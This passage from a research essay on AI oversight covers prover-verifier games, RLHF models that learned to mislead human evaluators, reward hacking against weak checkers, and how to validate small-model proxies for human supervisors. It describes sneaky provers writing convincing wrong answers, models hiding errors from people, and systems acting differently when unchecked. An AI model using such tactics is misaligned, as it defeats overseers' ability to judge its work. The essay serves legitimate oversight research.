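2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles, assigned at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
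3. The new solutions join the training data for the next verifier. A trick that worked in one round then tends to fail in the next, so the prover has to find another.

The size of the reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for other solutions to the same problem. For a solution that scores 0.8 above average, the rewards are:

| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
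|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Any solution that scores at or below average gets −1 in either role. The method needs known answers to train the verifier and to determine whether the prover's reward is positive or negative.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, with idealized players, the game reaches equilibrium only when the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one. Real models only approximate this, and the proof does not extend to human readers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person may misjudge even a check that someone else has prescribed.

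### Forty-five seconds per solution

In the main human test, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds for each and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They gave 15,983 judgments and received no feedback on their accuracy. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. A separate pilot with ten people covered the sneaky solutions.

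The researchers plotted the results by round without listing exact figures, but the directions are clear.

| Source of the solutions | Accuracy of the model | How well people judged the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Lowest of the three non-sneaky models | Well |
| Training for correct answers only | Highest | Less accurately and more slowly as training went on |
| Helpful role | Rose over the rounds to a middle level | More accurately and faster over the rounds, ending level with the starting model |
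| Sneaky role (pilot) | Low by design | Fairly accurately at first, then less so over the rounds |

OpenAI's research summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from the model trained only for correctness as when checking less optimized ones. That model had begun to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its writing later became largely unintelligible.

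The game avoided this but produced lower accuracy than training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover kept about half of the accuracy gain from correctness-only training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for correctness-only training.

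Solutions from the method were much easier for people to check than solutions from training for correctness alone. They were no easier to check than the starting model's solutions, although many more of them were correct.

The evidence on deception is weaker. The wrong solutions in the main test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, not attempts to mislead. In the pilot, people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue alone could have lowered their accuracy in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" for this reason. If the decline in accuracy is real, training against the small verifier also produced a model better at hiding mistakes from people.

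### What the transfer supports

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the gains for small models appeared to carry over to people. In their main test, solutions became easier for both the small model and people to check over the rounds. This supports sign agreement for one method on one family of tasks.

The study does not show that small verifiers would rank several methods as tests with people would. The pilot included one other method, which rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier and assigned no roles. Over the rounds, the verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. A researcher who looked only at the verifier would have counted both methods as successes. But this test, with only ten people, could easily have missed a real improvement. The team also tried a third reward but did not test it on people because training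 went worse.

The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Poorly chosen settings may explain some of these differences. Still, without human results, a researcher would not have known which verifier gave a useful prediction.

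The transfer may have occurred because both models had trained on human-written mathematics before the game began. A style familiar to such a verifier is probably familiar to people too. This familiarity would be a shared feature of the kind premise 2 requires, but it might be missing in a field where the model's reasoning resembles nothing people have written.

The contractors were weak supervisors largely because of the 45-second limit, since most adults can solve school mathematics problems if they have enough time. Clear, orderly writing helps a hurried reader, but it may help less when the reader does not understand the subject or has to check a program that takes days to review.

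### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a change in the opposite direction. They trained models to earn approval and measured how well people could judge their outputs. One model answered questions about QuALITY stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs.

The rewards were automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of the available tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in an earlier trial had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

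Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to evaluate each answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | People's error rate, before → after training (%) | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from Khan and colleagues' data | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
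| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. People spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator noticed its error.

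The programming reward was a good proxy by the usual standard of item agreement. Its verdicts correlated at 0.59 with people's, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. But both the reward and the people relied on simple tests, and the trained model exploited that reliance.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up caused much of this effect. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could respond only to how an argument sounded. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

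Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward and a newer model, and gave both the model and its reward model enough text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they used the newer model but kept the original text limits, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the gain. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human evaluation.

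The original team stands by its claim in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a supervisor without time to check a long document.

The critique gives good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF would mislead people this much. But the human measurements still show that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models. The disputed restriction is also relevant to oversight, because researchers want to understand what happens when a supervisor lacks the facts.

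When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded models only for true correctness, people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less than under the approval rewards, and their confidence in judging programs became better calibrated. Kirchner and colleagues, however, found that the same kind of reward made school mathematics solutions harder for people to judge. The effect of training for correctness on human checking may therefore depend on the task, so the benefit of the prover-verifier game may not carry over to other domains.

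### Why pressure on a checker changes its accuracy

A checker's error rate on ordinary solutions may not predict its error rate on solutions that a model has learned to write for it. Suppose half of a model's solutions are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 55% of all solutions, and 18% of those it accepts are wrong. Suppose training then leaves half of the solutions correct but makes the wrong ones more convincing, so the checker accepts 70% of them. The acceptance rate rises to 80%, which looks like progress, but the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises to 44%.

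*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a similar effect with model checkers. Before training, the weaker checker agreed with a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the stronger one agreed on 92%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained against the weaker checker improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained against the stronger checker was still improving at the end. Simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* could produce the same rise and fall.

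Kirchner and colleagues limited this problem by retraining the verifier on wrong solutions that earlier versions had rated highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues kept their reward fixed, so its weaknesses went uncorrected. This difference may explain much of the contrast between the two results. But retraining the verifier requires known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less relevant where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. This is true of many of the tasks that motivate oversight research.

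How to interpret a proxy result depends on whether the tricks that fool the small model also fool people. If they don't, people will reject solutions that the experiment counted as successes. If they do, people's approval will appear to confirm a wrong result. This second outcome is more likely when the proxy closely resembles people, because it shares more of their weaknesses. Human approval is therefore not enough to validate a method trained against a proxy; researchers also need to know which solutions are correct.

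### Later work on legibility

Kim and Lee tried to remove the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so a small verifier can check it. The translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the original game. The solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily.

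Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared the written reasoning of 12 models by giving a small model the first part of a larger model's reasoning and measuring how often it could then reach the correct answer. The choice of small model mattered little, since two of them ranked the 12 in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.90). The reasoning of more accurate models tended to be somewhat less useful to the small models (a correlation of −0.39), and the most accurate of the 12 ranked second to last.

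People might still rank the models differently, and continuing a solution is a different skill from finding a mistake in one. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines legibility by whether a person with the user's skills could follow the reasoning. But as Roytburg and colleagues note, the paper estimates this with an AI judge, so it also relies on a proxy.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports a study in which human participants rated one of four kinds of text: the raw reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of that reasoning, explanations written afterward, or correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. Participants found the raw reasoning the hardest to understand and the algorithm's the easiest. Roytburg and colleagues ranked DeepSeek R1 third of 12 for usefulness to small models.

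These results are compatible because one study compared R1 with other models and the other compared it with tidier texts. They suggest that the explanations that help small models may not be the ones people prefer. R1's reasoning is long and repetitive, which may give a small model more steps to build on but tire a human reader. The participants only rated the texts, so the study does not show whether they would have caught more errors in the versions they preferred.

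## What a decisive matched experiment would look like

Medical researchers have long had to decide when an easier measurement can replace the outcome that matters. A cancer trial may record how long patients go before their tumors start growing again, because waiting to see how long they live would take years. Doctors call such a measurement a surrogate endpoint. Proxy experiments make the same kind of substitution, so the rules for validating surrogates are a good model for validating proxies.

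### How medicine validates a surrogate

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a plausible surrogate can mislead badly. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. US regulators approved the drugs encainide and flecainide because they suppress extra heartbeats (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000, *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*).

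In CAST, doctors first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on one of the two drugs (7.7%) died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs improved the surrogate measure but more than doubled the death rate.

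Patients with more extra heartbeats are at greater risk. The mistake was to assume that a treatment that reduces the extra beats must also reduce deaths. Someone who trusts a proxy to choose methods because the proxy agrees with people on most questions makes a similar assumption.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a strict criterion: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, the surrogate has to capture the treatment's entire effect:

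P(true outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(true outcome | surrogate).

A proxy model can stand in for people only if two methods that work equally well with the model also work equally well with people. The simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* fail this test, because they gave Binary FeedME about the same score as the starting chatbot, while people scored Binary FeedME clearly lower.

Few surrogates could meet such a strict standard exactly. Small-model proxies have an extra difficulty because the model and the person it stands in for are separate supervisors, whereas a medical surrogate and the true outcome at least occur in the same patient.

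Buyse and colleagues measured the strength of the relationship instead, at two levels. At the patient level, they measured how closely the surrogate and the true outcome go together in the same person. At the trial level, they compared treatment effects across many trials, or across hospitals within a trial. In its simplest form, the trial-level model is

effect on true outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error,

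trial-level R² = 1 − (variance of the error / variance of the effects on the true outcome).

An R² of 1 means the effects on the surrogate perfectly predict the effects on the true outcome, and 0 means they have no predictive value. For proxies, each trial corresponds to one method tested on one task, and each patient to one question.

| Disease | Surrogate → true outcome | Patient-level association | Trial-level R² |
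|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | Time until the cancer progresses → survival | R² = 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Macular degeneration | Vision at 6 months → vision at 12 months | R² = 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Breast cancer | No cancer left after initial drug treatment → survival without relapse or similar events | Strong | 0.03 |

Buyse and colleagues accepted the surrogate for ovarian cancer and rejected the one for macular degeneration. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a later review (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022), reports the breast cancer result. Patients with no cancer left after the initial drugs had later events at less than half the rate of other patients. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a drug's effect on this surrogate barely predicted its effect on those events.

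The review gives several reasons why this can happen. Healthier patients may do better on both measures whatever the treatment, much as people and models both do better on easy questions. A drug may also affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate, such as a toxic side effect. Similarly, a long debate might tire a human judge but not a model.

### Why one experiment is not enough

A single trial lets researchers calculate only the ratio of a treatment's effect on people to its effect on models, and they have to assume that the ratio would be the same for another treatment. Khan and colleagues' debate experiment shows that this assumption is risky. People gained 0.45 times as much as models when debate replaced consultancy, but three times as much when consultancy replaced no help. The second ratio is rough, but no single ratio fits both comparisons.

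*Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukemia, cites a minimum of ten trials for a trial-level analysis. Its researchers had only two, so they divided the hospitals by region into 28 units. Oversight researchers could treat each task as a unit. This would show whether a method's effect varies between tasks in the same way for people and models, but it would add no new methods. The ovarian cancer analysis had 50 units, but all of them compared the same two drug combinations, so it supports predictions about that comparison much better than predictions about a new drug.

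Even ten methods may be too few. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) reports that Germany's health agency considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. With eight methods, an observed correlation of 0.90 has an interval of about 0.53 to 0.98. Meeting the German standard would take about 15 methods if the observed correlation were 0.95, and about 86 if it were 0.90.

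An oversight experiment could realistically test about 15 methods on people across several tasks, but probably not 86. That could establish or rule out a very strong relationship, but would leave a moderately strong one uncertain.

### Choosing tasks and supervisors

The strong model should do the tasks better than ordinary people, and researchers should be able to check the answers. Suitable tasks include competition mathematics, programming problems with a large hidden test set, and questions about technical documents. Earlier experimenters often had to create the gap in ability by hiding a story from the human supervisors or setting a short time limit. With the models of 2026, researchers can use tasks that people cannot do even with plenty of time, which is closer to the problem that motivates oversight research. They should write new questions so that no model has seen the answers in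 training.

Known answers matter because a weak judge can rank strong students in reverse order of accuracy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for yes-or-no questions when every student gets right everything the judge gets right. Suppose the judge is right on 70 of 100 questions. Student A is right on those 70 and 10 more, and student B is right on those 70 and 20 more. The judge agrees with A on 90 questions, the 70 they both get right and the 20 they both get wrong, but agrees with B on only 80. The judge therefore ranks B below A, even though B is more accurate, because B is right more often where the judge is wrong.

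The experiment also needs more than one kind of supervisor.

| Supervisor | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A group of non-experts | Provides the results that the proxy should predict |
| A second group of non-experts | Shows how well one group of people predicts another |
| A small model with the same accuracy | Tests the usual kind of proxy |
| A small model with the same accuracy and similar errors | Tests whether matching errors improves the prediction |
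| Correct labels with random errors added | Provides a simple proxy that a small model should outperform |

The second human group gives an estimate of the noise ceiling, which limits how well any proxy can appear to do.

Researchers should match small-model and human supervisors on their accuracy without help, measured on questions that aren't used in the main experiment. Matching them on accuracy under one of the methods being tested would hide part of the difference researchers want to measure.

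To also match people's errors, researchers could finetune several small models on people's answers to a separate set of questions, then keep the model that most often misses the same questions as people and chooses the same wrong answers. If this model predicts the human results much better than the other small model, the pattern of errors is probably what matters, and researchers will need some human data to build a good proxy. If both models fail, the cause may be something else, such as how people react to arguments.

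### Choosing methods and registering predictions

The methods should include some that researchers expect to fail, because a proxy that is only ever tested on good methods cannot show that it detects bad ones. These should be plausible failures. A method that ruins every answer would only inflate the correlation. The most useful choices are methods whose effects should differ between people and models:

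- Pooling several verdicts in consultancy helped human judges in Khan and colleagues' study but not model judges.
- Showing labellers the strong model's answer first may sway people but cannot sway a small model that never sees it.
- The confidence loss may help with a small model's errors but reinforce human errors that are easier to copy.

Researchers should choose the methods before seeing any results and test all of them with human supervisors, including the methods that do badly with small models. Otherwise they could not discover that one of those methods works well with people.

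The researchers would then run the model arm and publish its predictions before starting the human arm. For each method and task, they should predict the expected effect with people and give an uncertainty range. They should also name in advance which model is the official proxy. With five candidate models, one may match the human results by luck, and choosing it afterward would make the proxy look better than it is.

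The proxy also has to outperform simpler predictions. Before the human arm begins, researchers who have not seen the model results could write down their own estimates. If those estimates are as accurate as the proxy's, the proxy experiment has added little, even if its results correlate strongly with the human results.

### What the human arm would cost

A standard formula gives a rough sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level,

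n = 7.85 × variance / difference².

Suppose two students trained on human labels answer the same test questions, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of them. If their accuracies differ by 3 percentage points, the variance per question is 0.20 − 0.03², or about 0.199. Detecting this difference requires 7.85 × 0.199 / 0.03², or about 1,740 questions. The students are models, so answering takes no human time.

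An experiment with human judges needs new sessions for each procedure. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with one procedure and 65% with another. The two variances sum to 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4375, so each procedure needs 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.05², or about 1,370, sessions. At 11 minutes each, they would take about 250 hours per procedure.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more sessions. Distinguishing 70% from 67% takes about 3,760 sessions and 690 hours per procedure. With half as many sessions, the experiment would miss a real 3-point difference about half the time.

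The gap between the two kinds of experiment grows with the number of methods. Suppose a team wants to test eight methods and a baseline.

| | Human work needed | Hours for all nine conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on labels | 10,000 labels at one minute each, used nine times | 167 |
| Judging with help | 1,370 sessions of 11 minutes for each condition | 2,260 |

A few label-based methods, such as those that choose which example a person labels next, would still need new labels. Adding any other label-based method takes only computing time. A sensible first experiment would therefore test many label-based methods and only a few interactive ones, but it would not validate proxies for judges.

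### Differences between people, labels and training runs

These sample sizes assume that every verdict is independent. In practice, some people are better judges than others, so 20 verdicts from one person contain less information than one verdict from each of 20 people. If each person judges *m* sessions and a share *s* of the variation comes from differences between people, the required number of sessions grows by a factor of

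1 + (m − 1) × s.

With 20 sessions per person and a share of 5%, the factor is 1.95, which raises the 1,370 sessions to about 2,670. That would take 134 people and 490 hours per procedure. Having everyone use both procedures would reduce the number of sessions needed, because a person's general skill would affect both scores equally. The researchers would have to randomize the order, since people may improve with practice or get tired.

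For label-based methods, more test questions cannot make up for having only one set of labels. Another group of people would make somewhat different mistakes, and training the same student again could also change its score. For a comparison of two methods,

variance of the measured difference = L / (label sets) + R / (all training runs) + Q / (test questions),

where *L*, *R* and *Q* are the variances due to label sets, training runs and questions. Suppose the difference between two methods varies with a standard deviation of 2 points between label sets and 1.5 points between training runs. With one label set, one run per method and 1,740 questions, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so a real difference of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. With ten label sets, three runs on each and 5,000 questions, it falls to about 0.9 points, which restores the 80% chance of detection.

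Ten sets of 10,000 labels each would take about 1,670 hours. This makes the advantage over interactive experiments smaller than it first appears, though the labels can be reused for any number of methods. A pilot could show whether label sets vary this much. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 model judges, similarly recommends choosing sample sizes by estimating how much variation comes from runs, questions and presentation order.

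### Correcting model judgments with a few human ones

A matched experiment can use model judgments to reduce the amount of human work. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced a general way to do this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Researchers collect model judgments on many questions and human judgments on a small random sample, then use the sample to measure and remove the model's bias. For a method effect, the calculation is

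corrected effect = w × (model effect on the large set) + (human effect − w × model effect on the small set),

where *w* is the weight given to the model.

Suppose a method raises the model's accuracy by 8 points over 10,000 questions. On 500 other questions that people also judge, it raises the model's accuracy by 7 points and people's by 3. The model's gain on the smaller set is 4 points larger than people's, so with *w* = 1 the corrected estimate is 8 + (3 − 7) = 4 points. With *w* = 0, the estimate uses only the human data.

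The saving depends on how closely human and model results go together. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compare systems on the same items. For each item, they take the difference between two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. If automatic scores are plentiful,

share of human judgments saved ≈ (correlation between these differences)².

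A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of the human judgments, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. Roughly the same rule applies to judges' verdicts under a single procedure. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, agreement between GPT-4o and people was about 0.24 after correction for chance. If that figure is treated as the correlation, the saving is only about 6%, or around 80 of the 1,370 sessions. A team should not plan on large savings for tasks where people and models make different mistakes.

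The correction also doesn't validate the proxy. The human work it saves depends on the squared correlation, which has no sign, so even a model that tends to favor the opposite method from people could save work. The estimate applies only to methods that people have tried, so it cannot predict what people would do with a new one.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a related correction for rankings of ten models in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. The correction reduced mean squared error by 30% to 36% compared with human feedback alone. When they used only the model judge, the 90% confidence intervals for at least one pair of models almost never contained the true difference. A reward model supplied the "human" preferences, so the result is stronger evidence for the statistical method than for any claim about people. They also prove that, when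 human preferences are noisy, reliable estimates at the usual precision require continued human sampling, however good the judge is.

In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) identify two ways to misuse such corrections. Reusing a predictor's training data for the correction makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Researchers running a matched experiment therefore cannot use the same human answers to build the error-matched model and to correct its results. Results can also be biased if the missing human judgments differ from the rest. For example, if judges give up on the hardest questions, people will look more accurate than they are.

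### Grading the result

Health agencies give some kinds of evidence for a surrogate more weight than others. Weir and Taylor describe a scale that ranks biological plausibility lowest, an association between the surrogate and the outcome higher, and evidence from randomized trials that treatments change both highest. Researchers could rank evidence for proxies in a similar way once they have tested at least some methods on people.

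| Grade | Result | Reasonable use of the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same method comes first with people and models on one task | Choosing a method to test on people first |
| 2 | The signs and order of the effects mostly match on several tasks | Shortening a list of methods |
| 3 | Effects with models predict effects with people across many methods and tasks | Estimating how much similar methods would help people |
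| 4 | Registered predictions are accurate and well calibrated for methods not used to build them | Choosing between similar methods without a new human trial each time |

Agreement between the proxy and the human experiment on the best method is the weakest evidence, since a proxy with no predictive value would pick the best of eight methods one time in eight. To reach the top grade, a team could use half of the methods to estimate how model effects translate into human effects, then predict the results for the other half. If it made 20 predictions with 90% ranges, about 18 of the ranges should contain the human result. If the ranges were right and the predictions independent, 15 or fewer would contain it only about 4% of the time. The ranges must also be narrow enough to be useful, because a range from −50 to +50 points would almost always contain the result.

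Translating gains for models into gains for people matters because surrogates tend to make treatments look better than they are. Weir and Taylor cite an analysis of 185 trials in which effects were 28% to 48% larger on average when researchers measured a surrogate. They also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify predicting a real benefit. Suppose people gain half as much as models from a typical method, and the predictions for people have a standard error of 2 points. A method would then have to help models by about 8 points before the 95% range for people, 4 ± 3.9 points, excluded zero.

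A grade should apply only to methods and tasks similar to those tested. In medicine, evidence from another class of treatment may not qualify for the top level. Similarly, a proxy's success at predicting which training losses work would be little evidence that it can predict results for debate.

The researchers should also state in advance which results would count against the proxy. Any of these would do so if the human results were reliable:

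- The proxy's predictions are no better than those of researchers who had not seen its results, or those based on random errors.
- One human group predicts the other well, but the proxy predicts neither.
- On several tasks, the method that the proxy ranks first makes people's results clearly worse.
- Two methods have the same effect with models, but their effects with people differ by more than a margin set beforehand.

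A weak correlation in a small study would not be enough to reject the proxy, since noise could produce that result even with a good proxy. A clear failure would count against the model tested and the procedure used to choose it. Other models might still work, but their supporters would need to test them on new human data.

### Systems beyond every expert

The experiment would validate even a proxy with the highest grade only on questions whose answers researchers knew. The relationship between model and human results could change for systems whose work no expert can check. Future models may be much better at predicting and copying human mistakes, and may persuade people in ways no current model has tried. A system might also behave well on questions it expects researchers to check and differently on the rest.

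In medicine, some strong relationships between a proxy and an outcome have weakened. When patients with advanced colorectal cancer had few other treatments, the time until the disease progressed predicted survival with a trial-level R² of 0.98. Buyse, Saad and colleagues report that a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of only 0.46. They suggest that more effective treatments after progression can weaken such a relationship, and warn that past trials may not apply to drugs that work in a new way.

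Researchers can test whether the relationship between small-model and human results changes as the gap between supervisor and supervised model grows. They could run the experiment with schoolchildren, adult non-experts, students of the subject and experts, each supervising models of several strengths. They would use the smaller gaps to estimate how model effects translate into human effects, then register predictions for the largest gap. Suppose human supervisors gained 0.9 times as much as small-model supervisors at a gap of 10 points, 0.7 times as much at 20 points and 0.5 times as much at 30. If that trend stayed linear, the benefit to people would disappear at a gap of 55 points, and the proxy would be unreliable near there. A steady ratio would give some reason to trust the proxy a little beyond the tested range.

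Researchers could extend this test to experts by having them supervise a model on tasks that are hard for them to judge but can be scored later. For example, a computer can check a formal proof that few mathematicians could follow, and researchers can compare a forecast with the outcome even if no expert could confirm it when it was made.

Experiments with human supervisors face much of the same problem, because today's strong models may differ from future ones. But their results only have to generalize from one strong model to another, since the future supervisor will still be a person. Proxy results also have to generalize from a model supervisor to a human one. Testing a range of gaps can show how well results generalize across that second step as models improve, but it cannot rule out a system that behaves differently once it recognizes that nobody can check its work.
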